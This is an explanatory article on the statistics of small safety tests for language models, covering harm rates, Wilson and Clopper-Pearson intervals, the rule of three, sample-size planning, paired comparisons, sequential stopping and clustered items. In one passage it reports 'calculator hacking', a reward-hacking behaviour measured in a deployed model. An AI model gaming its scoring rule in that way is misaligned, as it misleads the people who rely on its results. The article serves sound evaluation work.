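# Small-Sample Safety Testing of Language Models: How Few Test Items Are Enough, and What New Ones Cost

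## What a safety test estimates and what it costs

A safety test for a language model is a set of prompts and a rule for deciding which answers count as harmful. The tester gives the model the prompts, applies the rule to each answer and reports the share that count as harmful. Developers run such tests before they release a model and publish the results in a document called a system card. Academic groups also run their own tests. Sizes range from a few dozen prompts to more than ten thousand. Small tests are common, mostly because good prompts are expensive to write and some tasks are expensive to run. Whether a small test is good enough depends on what the tester wants to estimate, and the best way to shrink a test depends on which part of the work costs the most.

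### One test, step by step

In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for its AI model Claude Fable 5.1. One test in the card uses requests that are harmful or clearly violate the company's usage policy, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. In one case, the model was asked what dose of a drug to inject. It declined to name the dose but gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading, which it describes as "deliberately conservative", flagged many answers like this for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use.

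Each answer is graded 0 or 1, and the score is the average. When Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with no instructions before the request, it answered harmlessly 94.67% of the time. With the standing instructions (the "system prompt") of the consumer site claude.ai, it did so 99.53% of the time. The model was the same, but the share of harmful answers was about eleven times higher without the system prompt.

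A *test item* is one prompt or task together with the rule for scoring the answer. The injection request would be a different item, with a different result, under a laxer rule. An *item bank* is a large set of existing items from which a tester can draw a shorter test. The banks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) include HarmBench (400 direct harmful requests), AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694 adversarial prompts), and SafetyBench (11,435 multiple-choice questions).

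A *judge* is an automatic scorer, and it can be crude. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists the judges of eight safety benchmarks. AdvBench matches strings of text, Do-Not-Answer uses a trained classifier, and HarmBench uses a second language model that reads the answer. OpenAI also uses language models as graders and labels a passing answer "not_unsafe".

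A *human label* is a trusted person's verdict on an answer, which testers treat as the truth when they check the judge. Some tests lack human labels where they need them most. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested one model in several languages, with 50 standard prompts and 25 "contextual" ones in each, and reports a failure rate of 24% (six answers) on the contextual prompts in Yoruba. A machine labelled those answers, and no Yoruba speaker has verified the labels.

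Last, the *harm rate* is the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt drawn at random from a stated population. This probability also reflects the model's own randomness, because a model normally samples its words and can refuse a prompt one time and give a harmful answer the next. The choice of population matters even more. Fable 5.1's 5.33% estimates a harm rate over Anthropic's policy-violating requests, with no system prompt and a strict grader. It does not estimate how often the model gives harmful answers to ordinary users.

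### Four things that 100 answers might estimate

Suppose a tester has 100 marked answers. Write *r*(*x*) for the chance that the model answers prompt *x* harmfully (the "query risk", which becomes important for rare harms). The tester could be after any of these:

- The score on a fixed bank, which is the plain average of *r*(*x*) over every item in the bank. If the bank is AIR-Bench, the 100 answers stand in for 5,594 items that the tester did not run.
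- The ranking of models. Only the order of the scores matters here, and an error that shifts every model equally does no damage.
- The harm rate in real use, which is the average of *r*(*x*) with each prompt weighted by how often users send it.
- The worst case over many prompts, meaning the highest *r*(*x*) anywhere or, in a form that is easier to measure, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts draws out a harmful answer.

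A test can rank two models correctly but badly misestimate how often each responds harmfully in use. Suppose a tester writes 100 hard prompts of a kind that makes up one in every 10,000 messages from real users. Model A answers 30 of them harmfully and model B answers 10 harmfully. On all other messages, both are harmless. The test correctly ranks B as safer than A. But the harm rates in use are 3 per 100,000 messages for A and 1 per 100,000 for B, so the test's rates of 30% and 10% are 10,000 times too high as estimates of the rates in use.

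A third model, C, might answer only 5 of the hard prompts harmfully but have a new fault that makes it answer one ordinary message in 10,000 harmfully. It would score best on the test, but in use it would give about 10.5 harmful answers per 100,000 messages, the highest rate of the three. Testing more hard prompts of the same kind would never reveal the new fault.

Developers know that test scores differ from error rates in use. The main safety test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of difficult conversations from production data, built around cases that existing models handled badly. The card states that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic" and gives earlier models' scores as a guide to relative performance.

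The relative performance can be wrong too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's hard-prompt tests with what happened after the release of several GPT-5-series models. For kinds of disallowed content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the hard prompts gave the right direction of change 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. The researchers also took real conversations that users had held with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next answer, and graded that answer. On the same comparison, this replay method was right 92% of the time. The hard-prompt tests exist for only nine kinds of content, so both percentages are uncertain, but the gap between them is large.

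Even with realistic prompts, the rate is hard to estimate. One behaviour Williams and colleagues tracked was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (satisfying the scoring rule without doing what the rule was meant to reward). The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and real environments, which are worst when a model uses tools whose state has since changed.

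The worst case is different because it depends on how many attempts the tester allows. OpenAI reports such a measure for automated attackers, in which the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n* attacks allowed. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the model will pass a test of 100 attacks only 37% of the time.

Repeating a plainly worded harmful request has a similar effect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When the models answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. A tester limited to 100 answers therefore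 has to choose how to use them. Asking 100 prompts once each gives some information about the average over prompts, while asking one prompt 100 times gives a good deal of information about that prompt but none about the others.

### Four costs

The cost of a test comes from writing the items, running the model on them, judging the answers, and repeating the run. These costs vary greatly from one test to another.

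For plain chat prompts, running and judging are nearly free. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates that each answer uses about 600 input tokens (word fragments, the unit of billing) and 300 output tokens, and that judging it uses another 800 input and 100 output tokens. At the low prices in that study, 225 prompts with 3 answers each cost about $0.06 per model, including judging. With 50 answers each, they cost about $0.95. The newest large models cost far more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same answers would cost roughly $11 and $189 before judging, and more if the model reasons at length before it replies. Even these amounts are small compared with the cost of an expert's working week.

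Agent tasks, in which the model carries out a long piece of work in many steps, use far more tokens than chat prompts. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, reports the cost of the model calls used to build it. Two language models proposed candidate items, four agents attempted them to show which ones worked, and a judge scored the attempts. The total was $1,224, of which 70% went on the agents' runs, 26% on the proposals and 4% on the judging. The runs used about 1.6 million input tokens per scored candidate, against 600 for a chat prompt. Of 1,046 scored candidates, 150 made it into the finished test, so the cost was $1.17 per candidate and $8.16 per usable item.

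Test items written by people cost far more. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. CUAD tests legal reading, not safety, but a safety item that a virologist or lawyer must write and check takes the same kind of labour.

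A few written scenarios can produce many test conversations. For its test on influence operations, Anthropic used sixteen scenarios, with specifications by its policy experts. Another Claude model played the user in ten conversations per scenario, for a total of 160. These carry less information than conversations from 160 separate scenarios would, because conversations from the same scenario resemble each other.

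Most methods for getting more out of a small test reduce one of these costs and leave the others alone, or even raise them.

| Family of methods | What it saves | What it does not save |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing informative items from a bank | Runs, and the judging that goes with them | Writing; earlier models must already have answered the bank |
| Correcting a judge with a few human labels | Human labels | Writing and runs |
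| Importance sampling for rare harms | Repeated runs of the same prompt | Writing; the tester also needs access to the model's probabilities |
| Generating items with a model | Human writing | Runs to filter the candidates, and checks on their quality |
| Replaying real conversations | Writing | Runs and judging, in very large numbers |

The savings in the top row can be large. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items were enough for several individual benchmarks, which cut the cost of running them by 97–99%. But they started with 5,255 items that other people had already written, and they used answers from up to 192 models to learn which items were informative. This method doesn't help a team that wants to test for a new kind of harm and has no bank of items. Similarly, a corrected judge lets a tester trust 10,000 automatic verdicts using only a few hundred human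 ones, but someone still has to supply the prompts and run the model on them.

### Why tests are small and rates matter anyway

The most obvious reason tests are small is that experts have to write the items. Bowyer and colleagues observe that benchmarks often shrink to tens or hundreds of items per task as they move towards specialised and realistic work. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark of around 300 problems. Long agent tasks also tend to keep tests small. MLE Bench, which tests models on machine-learning competitions, has 75 of them.

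Frequent releases increase the amount of testing needed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June; Fable 5.1 followed in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Each version needs new runs, and older models often do too, because the items change between releases. When Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated-attacker test and added seven, it reran the test on four models, eight times each. Items also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI introduced its harder conversations after scores on the older sets neared the maximum, and it has dropped two of its earlier tests for hidden malicious instructions for the same reason.

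Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the latest of these cards, noticed some decline in the harmlessness scores, though not enough to worry him. He accepts that with such frequent releases a developer more or less has to argue about each model's risks by comparing it with the last one, but he fears that each marginal change will be dismissed. Small tests make this worse. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the model's rate of appropriate responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm as 60%, give or take 14 points. With that margin, a decline of two or three points per release would go unnoticed for several releases.

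Users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, when it had some 700 million weekly users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. By July 2026 OpenAI had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Angell and colleagues calculate that a service with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm in each would give one harmful answer a day on average. With 2.5 billion answers a day, the same chance would give 2,500. A test of 100 answers is far too small to detect such rates. Even at 35.2 per 100,000, the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, 100 answers drawn at random from real traffic would contain no case about 97 times out of 100.

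## How much a small random sample can show

Before running any test items, a tester can calculate how far the measured harm rate is likely to be from the true rate. The calculation requires items drawn independently and at random from the stated population, which this section assumes throughout. Real test sets often do not meet this requirement because many of their items are related.

### The standard error and the normal interval

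Let *p* be the true harm rate, and score each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. A score differs from *p* by 1 − *p* with probability *p*, and by *p* with probability 1 − *p*. Its variance, the average squared difference, is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent scores add up, so the average of *n* scores has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

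SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With 100 items and a true rate of 5%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many items, because the standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of items.

The usual confidence interval rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The tester doesn't know *p*, so they use the measured rate *p̂* in the formula instead, which gives the interval *p̂* ± 1.96 SE. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for language model tests with many questions. About 47 independent conversations would give the 14-point margin around Fable 5.1's 60% in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

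The method is unreliable when harm is rare. If no answer in the sample is harmful, *p̂* and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Even three safe answers would seem to prove that the model is never harmful. This happens because the tester estimates the spread of the scores from the sample, and identical scores have no spread. One harmful answer in 50 gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible negative rates.

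### Intervals that work for small counts

The Wilson interval uses the same normal curve but doesn't put *p̂* into the standard error. It collects every value of *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error comes from that value of *p* itself. This gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval (with *z* = 1.96):

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

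If no answer is harmful, the upper end is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is well above zero for any small test.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. After *k* harmful answers, its upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more, so it tends to be wide.

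The Beta-Bernoulli interval is Bayesian. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible harm rates. A convenient choice is a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, and Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *k* harmful answers in *n*, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), and its middle 95% is the "credible interval". Given the prior and the test results, the true rate lies in this interval with 95% probability.

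*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* includes a multilingual test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using HarmBench requests in English and in machine translations into five other languages. The results give examples of these intervals at real sample sizes. The Wilson intervals below are from the paper, and the others are calculated from the same counts.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta-Bernoulli, flat prior |
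|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, standard: 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| Yoruba, standard: 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.05% to 10.6% | 0.5% to 10.4% |
| Yoruba, contextual: 6 of 25 | 7.3% to 40.7% | 11.5% to 43.4% | 9.4% to 45.1% | 11.6% to 43.6% |

The choice among the last three columns matters far less than the number of prompts. With 25 prompts, a measured rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to well over 40%. Even with a perfect score on the 25 English contextual prompts, the true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as 13.3%. The note therefore gives no weight to any single percentage and relies on the pooled result, which is 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in the five other languages and none to 75 in English. If the true rates were equal, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 800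 tests. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats translations of the same prompt as separate items. The direction of the difference is still fairly secure, but its size is not.

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often each kind of interval contains the true value. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 100% and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). At 100 items, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores repeatedly to estimate how much their average varies, failed in much the same way. Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, even in tiny tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these for a single rate, consider Clopper-Pearson too wide, and decline to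 name a test size above which the normal interval is safe.

Safety tests are a harder case than the simulation that produced the 2.5-point shortfall. The simulation spread true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so only one simulated model in 20 had a rate below 5%. If a model's true harm rate is 1%, a test of 100 items finds no harmful answers 37% of the time. The normal interval then collapses to zero width, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. Wilson and flat-prior Beta intervals contain it 92% of the time, and Clopper-Pearson intervals 98%. The normal interval does no better with 1,000 items if the true rate is 0.1%. Its reliability depends on the expected number of harmful answers, which is the number of items multiplied by the true harm rate.

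There is a case for using the Clopper-Pearson interval in safety work, where understating a harm is usually worse than reporting a wide interval. The reporting protocol of the MLCommons AI Safety Benchmark uses it, as does *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether agents that refuse harmful requests in text also avoid harmful actions when they use tools.

### When no answer is harmful

A clean result is common in safety testing, and it has a simple formula of its own. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the zero-failure bound:

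*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of *n* randomly sampled items fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Any higher rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

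Fifty clean answers therefore put the harm rate below 5.8%, with 95% confidence. Three hundred put it below 1%, 3,000 below 0.1%, and about 30,000 below 0.01%. (The table above shows 7.1% for 50 clean answers because half of the 5% error in a two-sided interval goes to the lower end, while the zero-failure bound puts all of it at the upper end.) Testing for rates below one in ten thousand requires other methods, since few testers can run and judge tens of thousands of separate items.

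In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the bound to existing test sets. A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174. A clean run on a 2,100-item version of SafetyBench gives 0.14%. The tester can rule out only rates above these limits, and the true rate may be far lower or just underneath. A model that answers one in 1,000 such prompts harmfully would still have a clean run on AdvBench 59% of the time.

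Kaur also compares how strongly a result favours one harm rate over another. A run of 520 safe answers is nearly 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. But the same run is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so a tester who was undecided between those two rates remains undecided. One harmful answer among the 520 would be stronger evidence for 0.1% than a clean run is for 0.05%. With 520 prompts and one candidate rate half the other, a harmful answer is the stronger evidence whenever the higher rate is below about 0.13%. The arithmetic supports both of Kaur's conclusions. Critics who call safety benchmarks worthless go too far, because a few hundred prompts give good evidence about common harms, and developers overreach when they cite the same clean run as evidence about rare ones.

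Readers can calculate any of these limits if the developer publishes both the number of flagged prompts and the total number tested. The model card for Claude 2 reports four flagged prompts out of 328, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, according to Kaur. Across nine such public documents, Kaur found only one harm result with both numbers stated exactly.

### How many items to plan for

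Turning the standard error around gives the number of items for a chosen margin *d*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The tester has to guess *p* before using the formula, based on an earlier model or a pilot run. For a rate of about 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points either way, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 items. A margin of 1 point would take about 1,825.

Measuring rare harms takes more test items, even though their scores vary less, because the margin of error has to shrink with the rate to be useful. A margin of two percentage points either side of a 5% rate is a relative error of 40%. Getting the same relative error takes about 2,400 items at a rate of 1%, and about 24,000 at 0.1%.

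Comparing two models costs more again. If each model answers its own random set of *n* items, the errors are independent and their variances add, so the difference between the two measured rates has variance

( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / *n*

For a difference to count as significant at the usual 5% level, it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The tester also wants a good chance of reaching that threshold when the models really do differ. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test, and 80% is the customary target. Since 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, the true difference must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

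*n* = 2.80² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / ( *p*₁ − *p*₂ )²

Telling a 5% rate from a 3% rate takes 7.85 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 items per model and 3,000 in all. Kaur calculates that telling 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670 per model.

Most published tests are much smaller. Kaur estimates that a test with HarmBench's 400 prompts has 18.7% power to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, so a developer who had halved the harm rate would fail to show it about four times in five. *Mind the GAP* had about 252 runs for each model under each set of instructions, and reports that it could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points. That was enough to detect the large effects it was testing for, but not the small changes between releases.

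### Giving both models the same items

A tester can measure the difference between two models much more precisely by giving both the same items and comparing their answers item by item. Some prompts are hard for every model, so a sample that happens to include many of them raises both measured failure rates. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels this shared increase.

In the formula, pairing subtracts twice the covariance (a measure of how far the two models' scores rise and fall together) from the variance of the difference. When responses are scored as harmful or safe, items on which both models get the same score add nothing to the difference in harm rates. If *b* is the share of items on which only model A is harmful and *c* is the share on which only model B is, the difference is *b* − *c*, and its variance is (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*. McNemar's test, the standard test for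 paired yes-or-no results, uses only the items on which the two models' scores differ.

In the earlier example, models A and B had failure rates of 5% and 3%. If both fail on the same 2% of items, A alone fails on 3% and B alone on 1%. Their scores then have a correlation of about 0.5, and a paired comparison needs about 780 items, whereas the unpaired comparison needed 1,500 for each model. If B fails only on items where A also fails, the paired comparison needs about 385. If the models' failures are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number of items each model must answer, which remains 1,500.

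Pairing reduces the number of items to write more than it reduces the number of runs. The unpaired comparison takes 3,000 different items and 3,000 runs. With pairing and a correlation of 0.5, the tester writes 780 items and runs each one on both models, for 1,560 runs.

Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever both models can answer the same questions. One of Miller's examples understates the benefit. For two models whose scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, Miller gives the reduction in variance as a third, so detecting a difference of 3 points would take 969 questions. Miller's formula gives a reduction of a half, so about 727 questions are enough.

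*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compares how often a model accepts two versions of the same input, and reports that the two answers disagreed in 5% to 20% of pairs. With 2,500 pairs, a tester can detect a difference in acceptance rates as small as about 2.5 points with 80% power if 20% of pairs disagree, and about 1.3 points if 5% do.

A paired test also needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 5% level, however many items both models passed. If two models are equally harmful, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Five disagreements would all fall on the same side, whichever side that is, more than 5% of the time, and six would do so about 3% of the time. The Yoruba contextual prompts just meet this minimum, with six harmful answers whose English counterparts were all safe, but that result needs some allowance for luck because the test covered five languages.

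### What a prior buys

Bayesian intervals are another way to get a tighter result from the same items, by using the tester's prior beliefs. With a flat prior, 50 answers with no harm lead to Beta(1, 51), which puts 95% of its weight below a harm rate of 5.7%, close to the zero-failure bound. If the tester instead starts from Beta(1, 99), whose average is a harm rate of 1%, the same 50 answers lead to Beta(1, 149), with 95% of its weight below 2.0%. Reaching 2.0% with the flat prior would take 148 harmless answers, so the stronger prior has the same effect as 98 more of them.

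A Beta(1, 99) prior is equivalent to a flat prior updated on 98 safe answers, so a tester who uses it credits the new model with 98 safe answers that it never gave. Those answers may be real ones from the previous model, but then the tester is assuming that the new model is as safe as the old one, which is what the test was meant to find out.

The prior assumption does the most damage when it is wrong. Someone who holds the Beta(1, 99) prior is 95% sure, before running any test, that the harm rate is below 3%, and puts the odds of a rate above 10% at about one in 34,000. Suppose a change in training has pushed the rate up to 10%. A test of 50 items would then typically produce five harmful answers. With the flat prior, the average of the resulting curve is 11.5%. With Beta(1, 99), it is 4%, and the tester ends up 95% sure that the rate is below 6.9%. That limit is lower than the 10% rate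 observed in the test, because the prior outweighs the data.

A tester can give the old answers less weight than the new ones. If each of the 98 old answers counts as half an answer, 50 clean answers from the new model give an upper limit of 3.0%. The right weight depends on how much has changed between the two models, and no formula supplies it. Changing the system prompt alone moved Fable 5.1's measured rate by a factor of eleven.

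Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors throughout for this reason. They accept that an informative prior can narrow the interval, but doing so reliably requires knowing how true rates are distributed, and testers seldom do. They also tested flat priors on simulated models whose true rates clustered around high, middling or low values. The intervals were too wide in the smallest tests, but this problem faded quickly as items were added. For a published safety figure, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow. An informative prior is easier to defend when a company uses it internally to decide where to test next, or when a report also gives the flat-prior result.

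### Stopping when the result looks good

All the confidence intervals above assume that the tester fixed the number of items in advance. Testers can be tempted to break this assumption by running another batch when the first result is disappointing.

Under the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, a tester can report a harm rate below 5% with 95% confidence after 59 items with no harmful answers, 93 with at most one, 124 with at most two, 153 with at most three, or 181 with at most four. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the claim is false, and each of these tests, if planned as the only one, would pass the model at most 5% of the time. But a tester who checks at all five points and stops at the first pass would pass the model about 12% of the time, because each check adds another chance to pass by luck.

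Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking a conventional significance test is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Website designers had the same problem when they watched results come in while comparing two versions of a page. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call ordinary confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" for people who make decisions based on results as they come in.

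The remedy is to use intervals that remain valid no matter when testing stops. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define a "confidence sequence" as a series of intervals, one after each item, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true value. An ordinary 95% interval limits the chance of a miss to 5% only if the number of items is chosen beforehand.

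One way to build such a guarantee is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the harm rate is 5% or more. The gambler starts with $1. Each safe answer multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each harmful answer multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or one fifth. Each multiplier is the probability of that answer at a 1% harm rate divided by its probability at a 5% rate. If the true rate is 5%, the bets are fair, and if it is higher, the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair or losing game has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. So if the stake reaches $20, the tester can stop and report a rate below 5%, no matter how often they checked the stake along the way.

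In this game, a run of safe answers reaches $20 after 73 items, compared with 59 in the fixed test. The game takes more items because the tester is free to look at the results at any time. One harmful answer raises the total to 113 items, compared with 93 in a fixed test. But a tester who would have planned 181 items, to allow for four harmful answers, can stop at 73 if none appears.

The guarantee held in simulations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested such methods for surveys in which people choose between two described options. The simulated respondents had no real preferences, and the analysis checked for a preference after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The conventional test found false preferences far too often, while the sequential test's false-positive rate stayed below its 5% limit. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same mathematics to language models,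 judging answers one at a time and stopping once the interval is narrow enough.

Bayesians often answer that they can stop whenever they like, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) rely on this property in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. The property holds, but it does not limit how often a tester will wrongly pass a particular model. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) found that constant checking with a Bayesian test produced more rejections of the hypothesis of no difference, but kept the share of those rejections that were false under control. That share is an average over many experiments whose true effects follow the prior. A tester with a flat prior might stop as soon as the posterior gives a 95% probability that a model's harm rate is below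 5%. If the rate is exactly 5%, this tester will wrongly pass the model about 12% of the time over five checks, so a regulator concerned about that particular model needs the confidence sequence.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents a Bayesian tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the credible interval, 97% by default, is narrower than a set width. In nine trial settings with about 200 items and ten repeats of each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Basing the decision on precision removes the temptation to stop when early results happen to be favourable, but near zero an interval can be narrow simply because the rare event hasn't happened yet. When the measured rate is below 1%, the tool therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the stopping rule.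 None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, since the lowest rate among them was about 5%, though Pilditch tested it separately. A narrow interval may also miss the true value. In a simulation of the tool's statistical model, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

Some sequential methods also choose which item to run next, which can change what the result means. Zhou and colleagues let an auditor pick the cases that look most likely to fail, and can sometimes firmly conclude after 20 observations whether the model has a weak spot of a certain size. Those observations can't give the average harm rate, because the auditor selected them for being likely to fail.

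Choosing which prompts to repeat may help little in safety tests. Kher and colleagues always gave the next run to the prompt whose result was most uncertain, which cut the number of runs by more than 40% on two sets of agent tasks. This method hardly helped on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, because the model refused nearly all of them every time and no prompt stood out as worth repeating.

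## Related items and repeated answers

Many tests use items that are not independent, to save writing time. A tester might write 30 harmful requests, have a language model produce ten versions of each, and report a test of 300 items. But a model that refuses a request in one wording will probably refuse it in another, so the second answer adds less information than an answer to a new request would.

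Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster. The items may be paraphrases or translations of one request, prompts built from one template, or questions about one document. Several answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. The *effective sample size* of a clustered test is the number of independent items that would give the same precision, and it can be much smaller than the actual number of items.

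### The design effect

The loss depends on how alike the scores within a cluster are. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of total variance in scores that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is 0, scores within a cluster are no more alike than scores from different clusters. If ρ is 1, all the items in a cluster get the same score, so one item per cluster would have been enough.

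Take a cluster of *m* items whose scores each have variance σ². The variance of their sum contains σ² once for each item, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *m*σ², which would be the variance if the items were independent, gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Clustering multiplies the variance of the test's average by this factor, so the effective sample size is the number of items divided by the same factor. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and notes that the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute for *m* when clusters differ in size.

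For 30 requests with 10 paraphrases each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 items give about as much information as 55 independent ones. At a harm rate of 5%, the standard error is 2.95 percentage points, compared with 1.26 for 300 independent items. If all 300 answers are safe, the upper limit on the harm rate is roughly 5.3% rather than 1%.

More paraphrases would hardly help. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, which is 60 in this case. With 100 paraphrases of each request, the tester would run 3,000 items and get the precision of 59 independent ones. Writing 30 more requests and dropping the paraphrases would give slightly more precision with only 60 runs.

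Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when clusters are large. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 70% smaller than the number of prompts. Anthropic's influence-operations test, with ten conversations for each of sixteen scenarios, would be equivalent to 84 independent conversations if ρ were 0.1 and 29 if it were 0.5.

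### Measuring the loss after a test

No one can reliably guess ρ by looking at a test. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90. The design effect was about 40, so roughly 5,000 questions gave about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for the correlation increased the margin of error on a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

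Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the loss from the test results themselves. For *N* items with scores *s* and average *s̄*, the formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*N*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. Two items that both score above the average, or both below it, increase the standard error, and a mismatched pair reduces it. If the scores within clusters are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

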